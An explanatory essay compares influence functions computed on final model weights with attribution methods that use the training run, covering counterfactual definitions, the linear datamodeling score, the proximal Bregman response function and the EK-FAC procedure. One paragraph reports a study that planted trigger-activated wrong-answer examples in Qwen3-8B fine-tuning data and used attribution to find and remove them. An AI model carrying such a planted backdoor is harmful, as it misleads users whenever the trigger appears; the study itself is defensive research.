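# Can influence functions on final weights replace attribution along the training run?

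## What training data attribution measures and what an outsider can see

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example affected a model's behaviour. A language model can learn from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its users may want to know which documents contributed to a particular answer, such as a false claim or a passage that looks copied. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) list several uses for these estimates, including interpreting, debugging and improving models, finding mislabelled data, and choosing data for later training.

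Some attribution methods need only the training data and the final weights, which are the model's parameters at the end of training. Others also need a record of the sequence of weights, data batches, learning rates and optimizer states during the training run. Few developers publish this record, so the central question for anyone studying a model that somebody else trained is how much they lose without it.

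### How a model trains

A model computes its outputs from a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The loss measures how badly the model did on an example. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. The query is the test input whose training sources someone wants to find. Suppose the query is "The capital of Australia is", with "Canberra" as the continuation. The loss is 0.69 if the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if it gives a probability of 0.1. If the training corpus contains an encyclopedia article about Canberra, the attribution problem is to estimate how much that article lowered the loss on the query.

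The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent trains the model by computing the average gradient on a small batch of examples, moving all the weights a short way in the opposite direction, and repeating this with the next batch. Bae and colleagues write one step as

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \frac{\eta_k}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla L(z_{ki}, \theta_k)$$

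where $\theta_k$ stands for the weights at step $k$, $z_{ki}$ for the $i$-th example in that step's batch, $B$ for the number of examples in the batch and $\nabla L$ for the gradient of the loss. The learning rate $\eta_k$ sets the length of the step, and developers usually vary it over the run. The Canberra article enters this calculation only at the steps whose batch contains it, and its push on the weights depends on where the weights were and how large the learning rate was at that moment. Many optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients, which make up most of what people mean by the optimizer state.

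The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it describes the curvature of the loss around given weights. A small move changes the loss much more in a sharply curved direction than in a flat one, where the weights can drift a long way with little effect on the loss. A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, so methods for large models use compact approximations such as EK-FAC. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training.

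### Influence as the effect of removal

The standard definition of influence is counterfactual. Train the model with the Canberra article, train it again without, and compare the loss on the query. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, write the influence of training example $z_j$ on query $z$ as

$$\tau(z_j, z) = L(z;\theta_{\setminus j}) - L(z;\theta)$$

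where $\theta$ are the weights after training on everything and $\theta_{\setminus j}$ the weights after training on everything except $z_j$. If the query loss is 0.69 with the article and 0.75 without it, the article's influence is 0.06, and the positive sign means that it helped. The usual name for this procedure is leave-one-out retraining.

Influence in this sense differs from relevance. If ten thousand pages in the corpus name Canberra as Australia's capital, removing any one of them may have no measurable effect, even though the model learned the fact from those pages together. A document that never mentions Australia can also have influence, for instance if the model learned from it how sentences of this form continue.

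Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that leave-one-out retraining for a whole dataset takes one training run on the full data, plus one for each example left out. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that training their 32-billion-parameter language model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors, which they price at 2.75 million US dollars. At that rate, testing a thousand documents one at a time would cost about 2.75 billion dollars, and those documents would be a tiny fraction of the 5.5 trillion tokens covered in the model's first training phase alone.

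Randomness in training also makes it hard to measure the effect of removing one example. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the batches. Two runs on identical data with different seeds give different models, with different losses on the query. Nguyen and colleagues measured how much this variation obscures the effect of a single removal, using image classifiers small enough to retrain without each example in turn. One training set held 150 handwritten digits and the other 500 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. For every pair of training and test images, they tested whether the average influence differed from zero by more than the variation between models would explain. When the initial weights varied, the average p-value (the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the true effect were zero) was 0.33 for the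 digits and 0.69 for the photographs. When the initial weights were fixed and only the batch order varied, it fell to 0.025 for the digits but was still 0.49 for the photographs. Only rarely could a pair's effect be clearly distinguished from the noise, and Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attribution only for such pairs.

That advice may be too pessimistic about whether the effect exists. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) removed single examples from a small dataset of concrete strength measurements and compared the retrained networks with an attribution method's predictions. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs but approached 90% when they averaged each case over hundreds of seeds. The effect of one example is therefore real and predictable, at least in a small network, but detecting it multiplies an already infeasible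 amount of computation by several hundred.

Averaging over seeds also changes what attribution measures. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, observe that the average gives an example's effect on the models a training recipe tends to produce, which may differ from its effect on the one model people use. To measure the effect on that model, they fix the initial weights and batch order and vary only the data. An outsider can do this only if they know the initial weights and batch order.

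### Two ways to avoid retraining

Retraining a model without each example would take too much compute, so researchers estimate the effect of removing it. A final-weights influence function treats the final weights as a minimum of the training loss. Removing one example changes that loss slightly, which moves the minimum, and the Hessian determines how far. The gradient of the query's loss then converts the shift in weights into an estimated change in the query's loss. Every quantity is computed at the final weights, so the method needs only those weights and the training data.

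Trajectory attribution uses information from the training run. Its most complete form, unrolled differentiation, traces how the update at each step where the Canberra article appeared affected the final weights through all the later steps. Doing this exactly requires the weights, batch and learning rate at every step. Less demanding variants use only a few checkpoints. Bae and colleagues used six in their experiments with one such method, SOURCE.

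Bae and colleagues explain that the extra information from the training run lets unrolled differentiation account for the optimizer and for training in stages, where a model learns from one dataset and then another. The method also still makes sense if training stopped before the loss reached a minimum. Influence functions cannot distinguish these stages. When computed on both datasets together, they assume that the final weights are optimal for both, although the model may have partly forgotten the first. Their derivation also assumes that a unique optimal solution exists and that training found it, which is generally not true of neural networks.

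These objections concern the formula's derivation. A formula derived from false assumptions can still rank documents in roughly the right order, so settling the dispute requires testing the rankings against actual retraining.

### The linear datamodeling score

Because single removals are so noisy, the usual test removes a large part of the data at once. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced this test as the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The tester draws random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time, retrains the model on each subset with several seeds, and averages the query loss over the seeds. The attribution method predicts those losses without retraining, by adding up its scores for the individual documents in each subset. The LDS is the Spearman (rank) correlation between the predicted and measured losses, averaged over many queries. It is 1 if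 the method puts the subsets in the right order, around 0 if it does no better than chance, and −1 if the order is reversed.

In a toy example, a model trained on four documents has a query loss of 2.00. An attribution method estimates that removing document A (the Canberra article) would raise the loss by 0.40, removing B would raise it by 0.20, removing C would raise it by 0.10, and removing D would not change it. The tester then retrains the model on four subsets of two documents each. The predicted loss for each subset is 2.00 plus the estimates for the two documents left out.

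| Documents kept | Predicted loss | Predicted rank | Actual loss | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2.10 | 1 | 2.30 | 2 |
| A, C | 2.20 | 2 | 2.25 | 1 |
| B, D | 2.50 | 3 | 2.70 | 3 |
| C, D | 2.60 | 4 | 3.10 | 4 |

The method has swapped the top two subsets and placed the others correctly. With $n$ subsets and rank differences $d$, the Spearman correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times 15} = 0.8$$

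The LDS does not depend on the size of the errors. Training on C and D raised the loss by 1.10 where the method predicted 0.60, but the score is the same as if the prediction had been exact. This is a gap in the test for influence functions, because the common Hessian approximations often get the order of effects right but their scale wrong by a large factor, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues note. A good LDS is therefore evidence of which data mattered more, but much weaker evidence of how much the loss would have changed.

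The swap in the toy case might also be luck, since losses of 2.30 and 2.25 are close enough for another seed to reverse their order. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measured how much of the variation between retrained models comes from seeds and how much from the choice of subset. The ratio of seed variance to subset variance, $\lambda$, was 3.43 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for a text classifier, and 0.39 for the small language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. With $R$ seeds per subset, seed noise shrinks an ordinary linear correlation by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$, and it pulls the rank correlation towards zero in much the same way. With five seeds, a flawless method would score only about 0.77 on the CIFAR-10 task but 0.98 on the text classifier, so comparing raw scores across tasks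 can be badly misleading.

Using few subsets lowers the score too. If the data are roughly Gaussian, as Vary and colleagues observed, their formula implies that a method with a true rank correlation of 0.50 would average about 0.41 in tests with four subsets and just under 0.50 with a hundred. With the correction their paper gives, four subsets were enough on CIFAR-10 to estimate the average score over many queries to within about 3%, but four are still far too few for any single query.

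The test still takes a lot of compute. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets, with 20 seeds each for CIFAR-10 and five each for GPT-2, which comes to 2,000 and 500 training runs. The GPT-2 runs were short fine-tuning runs (extra training of an existing model on a small dataset). Retraining a model the size of Olmo 3 five hundred times to grade an attribution method is impractical, so the strongest evidence on either family of methods comes from small models, and applying it to large ones requires some extrapolation.

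### What outsiders have to work with

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels of access. At the highest level, an investigator has the training algorithm and can rerun it on altered data, so leave-one-out retraining is possible in principle. At the intermediate level, the investigator lacks the algorithm but has checkpoints or saved gradients, along with details such as learning rates, which make trajectory attribution possible. At the lowest level, the investigator has only the final model. Developers typically have the two higher levels of access to their own models, while everyone else typically has the lowest. Wei and colleagues also count a case as final-model-only if the algorithm is public but too expensive to rerun, and most universities are in this position with large language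 models.

They also conclude that no one can establish what an example contributed during training from the final model alone. They propose instead measuring how sensitive the final model is to the example now, by training it further with and without that example. Whether this is an acceptable substitute depends on why someone wants the attribution.

All three levels assume access to the training data, which outsiders lack for most downloadable models. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the public documentation of 41 language model releases. None of the 27 releases it classed as open-weight met its criterion for replicable training data or gave access to the training code, while all 14 it classed as open-source did both. This split is partly a product of the classification, which took the availability of data and code into account, and the sample was selected. Still,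 an outsider with a typical open-weight model has less access than even the lowest of the three levels requires. An influence function needs the gradient of each candidate document and the curvature of the loss over the training data, and an outsider can compute neither for a corpus they haven't seen.

If influence functions on the final weights are accurate enough, outsiders can study how the data affected the model once a developer releases the weights and the corpus. Otherwise, they also need some record of the training run, which the developer has to save during training.

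Some developers already release checkpoints from along the training run. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses public checkpoints from the OLMo, LLM360 and Pythia model families, and the Olmo 3 release includes the data, the code and all its intermediate checkpoints. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of experimental language models, includes 386 full training states, the order of the training data and the code to regenerate the data behind any step. Most of those states are 40 billion tokens apart, so unrolled differentiation through every update would require rerunning the training between them.

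## Choosing what the attribution should measure

Two attribution methods can rank the same documents differently even when both are accurate, because they may estimate the effects of different changes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, break an attribution score into three choices: which behaviour to measure (such as the loss on the query), what to do to the training example (such as removing it or slightly lowering its weight), and how the model is then trained (from scratch, further from its final weights, or for a single gradient step). Disagreement between two methods is evidence of inaccuracy only if they make all three choices the same way, in which case at least one of them must be inaccurate.

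Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a regularised logistic regression that classifies small pictures of clothing. Its loss has a single minimum, which leaves little room for error. Starting from that minimum, they computed how the query's loss responds to each training example after one gradient step, after five unrolled steps, and after the model settles at a new minimum. An influence function estimates the last of these responses. The one-step and five-step rankings were close, but the influence function's ranking was nearly uncorrelated with the one-step ranking. A low correlation between a final-weights influence function and a score from the training run therefore doesn't show that either is wrong. The two may also agree over a full training run, which has far more than five steps. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that under certain conditions unrolled differentiation approaches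 the influence function as training continues.

### Four possible targets

In the formulas below, $D$ is the training data, $D_{\setminus j}$ is the same data without example $z_j$, and $\theta(D,\xi)$ is the final weights after training on $D$ with seed $\xi$. As before, $L(z;\theta)$ is the loss on the query $z$.

The average effect of removal compares retrained models over many seeds:

$$\tau_{\text{avg}}(z_j,z)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[L(z;\theta(D_{\setminus j},\xi))-L(z;\theta(D,\xi))\big]$$

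A developer deciding whether to leave a source out of the next model's training data would want this number. The LDS also tests it, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out, but for groups of documents rather than single ones.

The effect of skipping an example at one step belongs to one particular run. Suppose the batch at step $s$ of a run with $T$ steps contained the Canberra article. Someone repeats the run, omits the article's gradient from that one update, keeps the seed, the other examples and the learning rates as they were, and arrives at slightly different final weights $\theta_T^{-(j,s)}$. The effect is

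$$\tau_{\text{step}}(z_j,z,s)=L(z;\theta_T^{-(j,s)})-L(z;\theta_T)$$

Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a formula for how this effect depends on timing when the change is small. The omission first shifts the weights by $\frac{\eta_s}{B}\nabla L(z_j,\theta_s)$. In a direction with curvature $h$, each later step with learning rate $\eta$ then multiplies the shift by $1-\eta h$. If $\eta h$ is 0.1, only 0.5% of the shift remains after fifty steps, but if $\eta h$ is 0.0001, 99.5% remains. So the same article can matter a lot at one step and hardly at all at another. Leaving it out at every step where it occurs gives its total effect on this run, which is what Ilyas and Engstrom measure.

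When a model's behaviour determines its later training data, as in reinforcement learning, skipping an example also changes the data the model would have produced next. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) distinguishes between keeping the later data fixed and collecting it again with the altered model. It also separates an item in a dataset from one occurrence of that item during training, and attributes most disagreement in its field to such differences in what is measured rather than to the quality of the estimators.

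Removal can also change how much models vary from run to run. Let $P_D$ be the distribution of the query's loss over seeds. The shift in the whole distribution is

$$\tau_{\text{dist}}(z_j,z)=\Delta\big(P_D,\,P_{D_{\setminus j}}\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is any measure of difference between distributions. The difference in means gives the average effect of removal again. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also use the difference in variance and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the outcomes of one set of runs to reproduce the other. In a small regression problem, they found that the data point with the largest effect on the mean was not the one with the largest Wasserstein effect. Removing the latter point changed the average prediction only modestly but made the retrained models much less certain. On handwritten digits, they picked out examples whose removal would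 change the variance a lot and the mean very little, and retraining confirmed the prediction. An LDS based on averages would miss such examples.

Finally, there is the sensitivity of the given final model, with weights $\theta^f$, which Wei and colleagues measure by further training:

$$\tau_{\text{sens}}(z_j,z)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[L(z;\theta^f+\Delta\theta(D_{\setminus j},\xi))-L(z;\theta^f+\Delta\theta(D,\xi))\big]$$

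Here $\Delta\theta(D,\xi)$ is the change in weights that further training on $D$ produces, and $\xi$ now fixes only the order of the batches in that extra training. The result depends on how long the extra training lasts. The effect may be too small to measure if the training is too short, and the result may no longer describe the starting model if it is too long. Wei and colleagues leave the right length open.

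### Which behaviour to measure

All four formulas use the loss on the query, which is the usual choice. Li and colleagues show that this choice can decide which family of methods looks better. They trained an image classifier on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, gave 20% of them wrong labels, and tested how well attribution scores could find the errors. The trajectory method was TracIn, which adds up products of gradients at several checkpoints. The influence function used LiSSA, which iteratively approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient. They measured each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and was about 0.20 for a random one.

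| Behaviour measured on trusted examples | TracIn | Influence function (LiSSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.349 | 0.535 |
| Logit of the correct class | 0.602 | 0.421 |
| Margin over the strongest wrong class | 0.468 | 0.587 |

A logit is the model's score for a class before it converts scores to probabilities. The influence function would have scored far higher than TracIn in a test that used only the loss, and TracIn would have scored higher in one that used only the logit. At their best, the two methods did about equally well on this measure. When Li and colleagues removed the top 10% of suspects and retrained, TracIn with the logit raised test accuracy by 3.20 percentage points, and the influence function with the margin raised it by 2.21.

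The choice of what to measure also mattered for a language model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions, including planted examples that taught it to answer wrongly when a trigger appeared in a certain context. TracIn scored 0.872 at finding the planted examples using the logit of the answer, but only 0.481 using the loss averaged over the whole response. Removing the 10% of examples ranked highest by the logit measurement cut the trigger's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%. Someone investigating a false claim should probably measure the tokens that state it, because averaging over a long response dilutes the effect of the few tokens that carry the answer.

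### Why influence functions looked fragile

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) provides the best-known evidence against influence functions in neural networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence scores with retraining on image classifiers of increasing size. For handwritten digits, with the highest-loss test image as the query, the rank correlation was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 weights and 0.22 in ResNet-50, a much deeper network. In a tiny network that classifies iris flowers, the correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.51 when they trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images used as queries. The pattern wasn't entirely consistent, since a 13-layer network without weight decay still reached 0.73 on CIFAR-10.

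To save compute in these comparisons, Basu and colleagues removed an example and continued training from the final weights instead of retraining from scratch. In the digit and CIFAR-10 experiments, they continued for about 6% of the original number of steps. They found that this gave similar correlations to full retraining. But as Wei and colleagues note, Basu and colleagues did not average over repeated runs or correct for the model's continued improvement. This correction could matter a lot on ImageNet. When Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet model for two more epochs (passes through the data) with every image included, the loss on one query fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. The effect of one image in 1.2 million would be very hard to see against changes of this size. Basu and colleagues called their ground truth noisy and suggested removing groups of images instead.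 *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) also revisits these experiments and examines the metrics that researchers use to validate the scores.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out which change an influence function does approximate. They named it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the weights $\theta^s$ at which training stopped, whether or not they are a minimum of the loss, and finds the weights that solve

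$$\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta^s,x_i)\big)-\frac{1}{N}L(z_j;\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $f(\theta,x_i)$ is the model's output on training input $x_i$, and $\lambda$ is now the strength of the damping. $D_i$ is the Bregman divergence between a new output $y$ and the present output $y^s$:

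$$D_i(y,y^s)=L_i(y)-L_i(y^s)-\nabla L_i(y^s)^{\top}(y-y^s)$$

The divergence is zero when the output stays the same and penalises changes. For a language model's usual loss, minimising it means training on the model's own predictions instead of the real text. Suppose the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 in another training sentence where that word is correct. Ordinary training would push the probability towards 1, but the divergence term holds it near 0.5. The middle term of the objective raises the loss on the removed example, and the last term keeps the weights close to where they were. The solution is a model that has partly unlearned one example and otherwise changed as little as possible.

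Bae, Ng and colleagues identified five sources of the difference between an influence score and retraining from scratch:

- The warm-start gap arises because retraining begins at the initial weights, whereas the influence function describes a change around the final ones. A neural network has many minima, so the two can end in different places.
- The proximity gap comes from damping, which penalises movement away from the final weights.
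- The non-convergence gap appears when training stopped before reaching a minimum. More training on the real loss would then change the model even if nobody removed anything.
- Linearisation error comes from treating the model's response to removal as a straight line.
- Solver error comes from approximating the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient.

To measure these, they removed 20 random training examples one at a time and computed how far each source moved the network's outputs on the training data. The table gives the average distances for five of their models. Distances can't be compared across rows, because the models have different kinds of output.

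| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer diagnosis | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Small network, clothing pictures | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, handwritten digits | 20.74 | 14.33 | 11.41 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
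| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

In the neural networks, nearly all of the difference comes from the three gaps, which reflect a change of target. Only linearisation and solver error are mistakes in estimating the PBRF. Together they make up about 5% of the summed distances for the transformer, the only language model in the set, and 0.2% for the clothing classifier. Both shares are small, but the transformer's larger share suggests that results from image classifiers may be too optimistic for language models.

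These distances make the influence function look somewhat more accurate than it is. Removing one example barely moves a model under an objective that penalises almost every change, so even a poor estimate of the movement would be off by only a small distance. Correlations are better evidence. Across five networks trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between influence scores and the PBRF ranged from 0.52 to 0.99, while the correlation with retraining from scratch ranged from −0.08 to 0.12. The agreement with the PBRF is convincing for small networks, but the lack of agreement with retraining is less convincing because each removal had only one retraining run and a rank correlation over 20 removals has a standard error of about 0.23.

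Bae, Ng and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not inherently fragile and that earlier studies were wrong to use retraining as the reference. On this view, a poor match with retraining is weak evidence about whether the calculation is accurate. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know the effect of retraining. Wei and colleagues also object that the alternative reference, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), uses an unusual objective chosen to be close to influence functions.

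In an appendix, Bae, Ng and colleagues report a test with ordinary training losses. They continued training from the final weights twice, once with all the data and once without the example being scored, and took the difference. Compared with only continuing without the example, this raised the rank correlation with influence scores from 0.37 to 0.61 on concrete strength, from 0.57 to 0.75 on the energy efficiency of buildings, from −0.14 to 0.53 on images of digits, and from 0.24 to 0.52 on images of clothing. Much of the apparent fragility of influence functions in these cases came from failing to subtract the effect of extra training.

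### Further training as the reference

Wei and colleagues developed this subtraction into a reference for any method that uses only the final model. They trained small networks on four tables of data (concrete strength, energy efficiency, credit risk and personal income), a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 photographs, and the language model BERT on SST-2, a set of sentences with positive or negative sentiment. From each table they chose 100 training examples to leave out one at a time, and from the image and text data they chose 50. They repeated the further training for each omission with 100 seeds. The reference score for example $i$ was

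$$a_i=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{s=1}^{100}\Big[L(z;\theta_{i,s})-\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i'}L(z;\theta_{i',s})\Big]$$

where $\theta_{i,s}$ are the weights after further training without example $i$ under seed $s$, and $l$ is the number of examples in the experiment, 50 or 100. The second term is the average loss over all the omissions, so $a_i$ is positive if leaving out example $i$ hurts the query more than leaving out a typical one. Wei and colleagues had first subtracted the loss after further training on the full data, as in the definition of sensitivity. On the income data and SST-2, this left an offset that drifted from one measurement to the next and made the results very noisy.

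They removed an example by subtracting a small share of its loss at every step, rather than dropping it from the one batch per epoch where it appeared. This spreads the removal evenly and makes it depend less on the luck of the batch order. For each query they then compared the list of reference scores $a$ with a method's list $\hat a$ by cosine similarity,

$$\frac{a\cdot\hat a}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert\hat a\rVert}$$

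which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. It ignores a method's overall scale but takes account of the signs and relative sizes of its scores, which a rank correlation partly discards.

The simplest methods did best at first. Grad-Dot takes the dot product of the query's gradient and the training example's gradient at the final weights, ignoring curvature. Its similarity to further training was among the highest at the start, then declined as that training continued. Influence functions that used LiSSA or a related solver were steadier, and on some datasets they improved with more training, but they never reached the best early scores of the simple methods. EK-FAC did worse than LiSSA on three of the tabular datasets and equally well or better on the income, image and text data. With a different optimizer for the further training, influence functions also peaked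 and then declined on the concrete and energy data. This fits the earlier finding in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) that influence functions accurately predict the effect of fine-tuning on a slightly altered loss only for a limited time.

All the methods were much weaker on images and text. On SST-2, almost every reference score was close to zero, and the same two training sentences, "a fresh infusion" and "outnumber the hits by three-to-one", had the most influence on nearly every query. A gradient-based method has little to match in such a list apart from one or two large values. Only 50 examples were omitted, so it is hard to know how typical this pattern is of the full dataset. For language models, these weak results are the most worrying part of the experiment, because the methods did poorly even against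 the reference that should suit them best.

Averaging over seeds brought the reference closer to the methods' scores in every case, and most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 seeds. The procedure still takes a lot of compute. Each run of further training for BERT took about 12 minutes, so 50 examples and 100 seeds needed about 1,000 GPU-hours. Wei and colleagues also compared the methods with leave-one-out retraining from scratch on the concrete and energy data. Even the scores that tracked further training fairly well on these tables had almost no correlation with the results of retraining from scratch.

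### Sensitivity and contribution

Sensitivity is a reasonable target for attribution because it concerns the model people actually use, and anyone with the weights and the data can measure it directly. It can also help find mislabeled examples. Wei and colleagues flipped the labels of 20% of the examples they were testing, then used further training to find them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the scores were 0.995 on SST-2, 0.758 on the credit data and 0.627 on the income data. Someone about to fine-tune a model has an even more direct reason to care which examples would change it most.

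However, many people who ask for attribution want to know what happened during training. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) lists data governance, auditing, pricing and debugging among the main uses. A novelist who suspects that a model learned a passage from their book wants to know what the book contributed, and sensitivity can mislead them. If the model has learned the passage so well that it gives each next word a probability close to 1, the passage's gradient is close to zero, and including the passage in a little more training will make almost no difference. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity may be hard to measure once a model has saturated on an example. A low score therefore can't rule out that the book was the source.

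Removal is harder when the corpus holds several copies of the book, because an auditor would have to remove them all together. Pricing raises the same problem when several suppliers sell similar data. Shapley-style valuations address it by averaging a source's contribution over many combinations of the other sources, which requires even more training runs or estimates of their results.

For debugging, the right measure depends on the developer's goal. A developer who wants to know why a model makes a mistake needs to measure how the data contributed to it, but one who plans to correct the mistake with a short round of fine-tuning may only need sensitivity. I think the objection is right for copyright and audit questions, because sensitivity scores can suggest which documents to examine but can't establish that a document was responsible, however accurate the scores are.

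| User's question | Matching target | Direct way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Would our next model still make this claim if we left out this source? | Average effect of removal | Retrain with and without the source over many seeds |
| How much did this book contribute to the released model's answer? | Effect of skipping it at every step where it occurred in that run | Repeat the run without any copy of the book, with the same initial weights and batch order |
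| Did seeing this document late in training matter more than seeing it early? | Effect of skipping it at one step | Repeat the run from each of those steps without the document |
| Which data make our results vary between training runs? | Shift in the distribution of trained models | Retrain over many seeds and compare the spread |
| How should several suppliers share a payment? | Average effect of removal, over many combinations of suppliers | Retrain on different combinations of their data |
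| Which examples should we check before fine-tuning this model? | Sensitivity of the final model | Train further with and without each example and average over seeds |

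## Computing EK-FAC influence from the final weights

An influence function estimates how far the minimum of the training loss would move if one example counted for slightly less. The derivation is short, and each assumption is used at a specific step.

### Deriving the formula

Write the training loss as the average over all $N$ examples, $R(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i L(z_i;\theta)$. If training has reached a minimum, the gradient of $R$ is zero at the final weights $\theta$. Now give example $z_j$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The minimum moves to new weights $\theta(\epsilon)$, where the gradient of the altered loss is zero:

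$$\nabla R(\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z_j;\theta(\epsilon))=0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ and then setting $\epsilon$ to zero gives

$$H\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z_j;\theta)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z_j;\theta)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of $R$. Removing the example means setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/N$, which shifts the weights by about $\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla L(z_j;\theta)$. The dot product of this shift with the query's gradient is the estimated change in the query's loss:

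$$\tau(z_j,z)\approx\frac{1}{N}\nabla L(z;\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z_j;\theta)$$

We can check the estimate's accuracy on a model with a single weight. Suppose the weight is the model's prediction for each of the numbers 2, 4, 4 and 10, and the loss is half the squared error. The best weight is the mean, 5, and the curvature is 1. The gradient for the number 10 is 5 − 10 = −5, so the formula predicts that removing it shifts the weight by −5/4, to 3.75. The correct new weight is the mean of the other three numbers, 3.33. The estimate is off because removing a quarter of the data is a large change, and the error would nearly vanish with thousands of examples.

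The other assumptions matter more for neural networks. Setting the gradient of $R$ to zero assumes that training converged. If it stopped early, the formula describes the movement of a minimum that the model never reached. Inverting $H$ assumes a unique minimum, because the inverse exists only if the loss curves in every direction. In a flat direction, many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, and the formula doesn't determine which one retraining would reach. Writing the loss as a single average assumes one fixed dataset, so two documents with the same gradient at the final weights get the same score, even if training used one in its first hour and the other in its last.

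Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, avoid the first two of these assumptions by replacing $H$ with $G+\lambda I$, where $\lambda$ is the damping and $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix:

$$G=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}J_i^{\top}C_iJ_i$$

Here $J_i$ contains the derivatives of the model's outputs on example $i$ with respect to the weights, and $C_i$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. Using $G$ treats the outputs as linear in the weights. $G$ never has negative curvature, so $G+\lambda I$ always has an inverse, even if training stopped before reaching a minimum. However, the formula now approximates the proximal Bregman response function instead of retraining, and it still assumes one fixed dataset.

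### The procedure

$G$ is as large as the Hessian, so EK-FAC approximates it. The first simplification is to ignore all curvature between layers, which leaves one block of $G$ per layer. Within a layer, the gradient for one token is the product of two short lists: the layer's inputs $a$ and the output gradient $g$, which says how the loss changes with each of the layer's outputs. EK-FAC summarises the two lists separately. The steps are:

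1. Run a sample of the training text through the model. At each position, draw a next token from the model's own predictions and compute the gradients for the drawn token. For each layer, average the products $aa^{\top}$ into a matrix $A$ and the products $gg^{\top}$ into a matrix $S$.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, which are the directions that each matrix stretches without turning. Each pair of eigenvectors, one from $A$ and one from $S$, defines a direction among the layer's weights.
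3. Go through the sample again, project each sequence's gradient onto each of these directions, and average the squares. The averages are the corrected eigenvalues, which estimate the curvature in each direction.
4. Add the damping to every eigenvalue. Grosse and colleagues used a tenth of the layer's mean eigenvalue.
5. Compute the query's gradient, express it in the new directions, divide each component by its damped eigenvalue, and convert the result back to the original weights.
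6. Compute the gradient of each candidate document at the final weights, take its dot product with the result of step 5, and add up the layers.

Step 1 uses drawn tokens instead of the real next tokens because, for a language model's usual loss, the outer products of the drawn tokens' gradients average to exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix. The real tokens give a different matrix with less favourable properties.

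Skipping step 3 gives the older method K-FAC, which multiplies the eigenvalues of $A$ and $S$ together. That would be correct if a layer's inputs were independent of its output gradients. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018) introduced step 3 as a way to train networks faster. Step 3 also helps in transformers, where step 1 wrongly treats the tokens of a sequence as independent. Because step 3 uses the gradient of the whole sequence, it gets the curvature right along each chosen direction.

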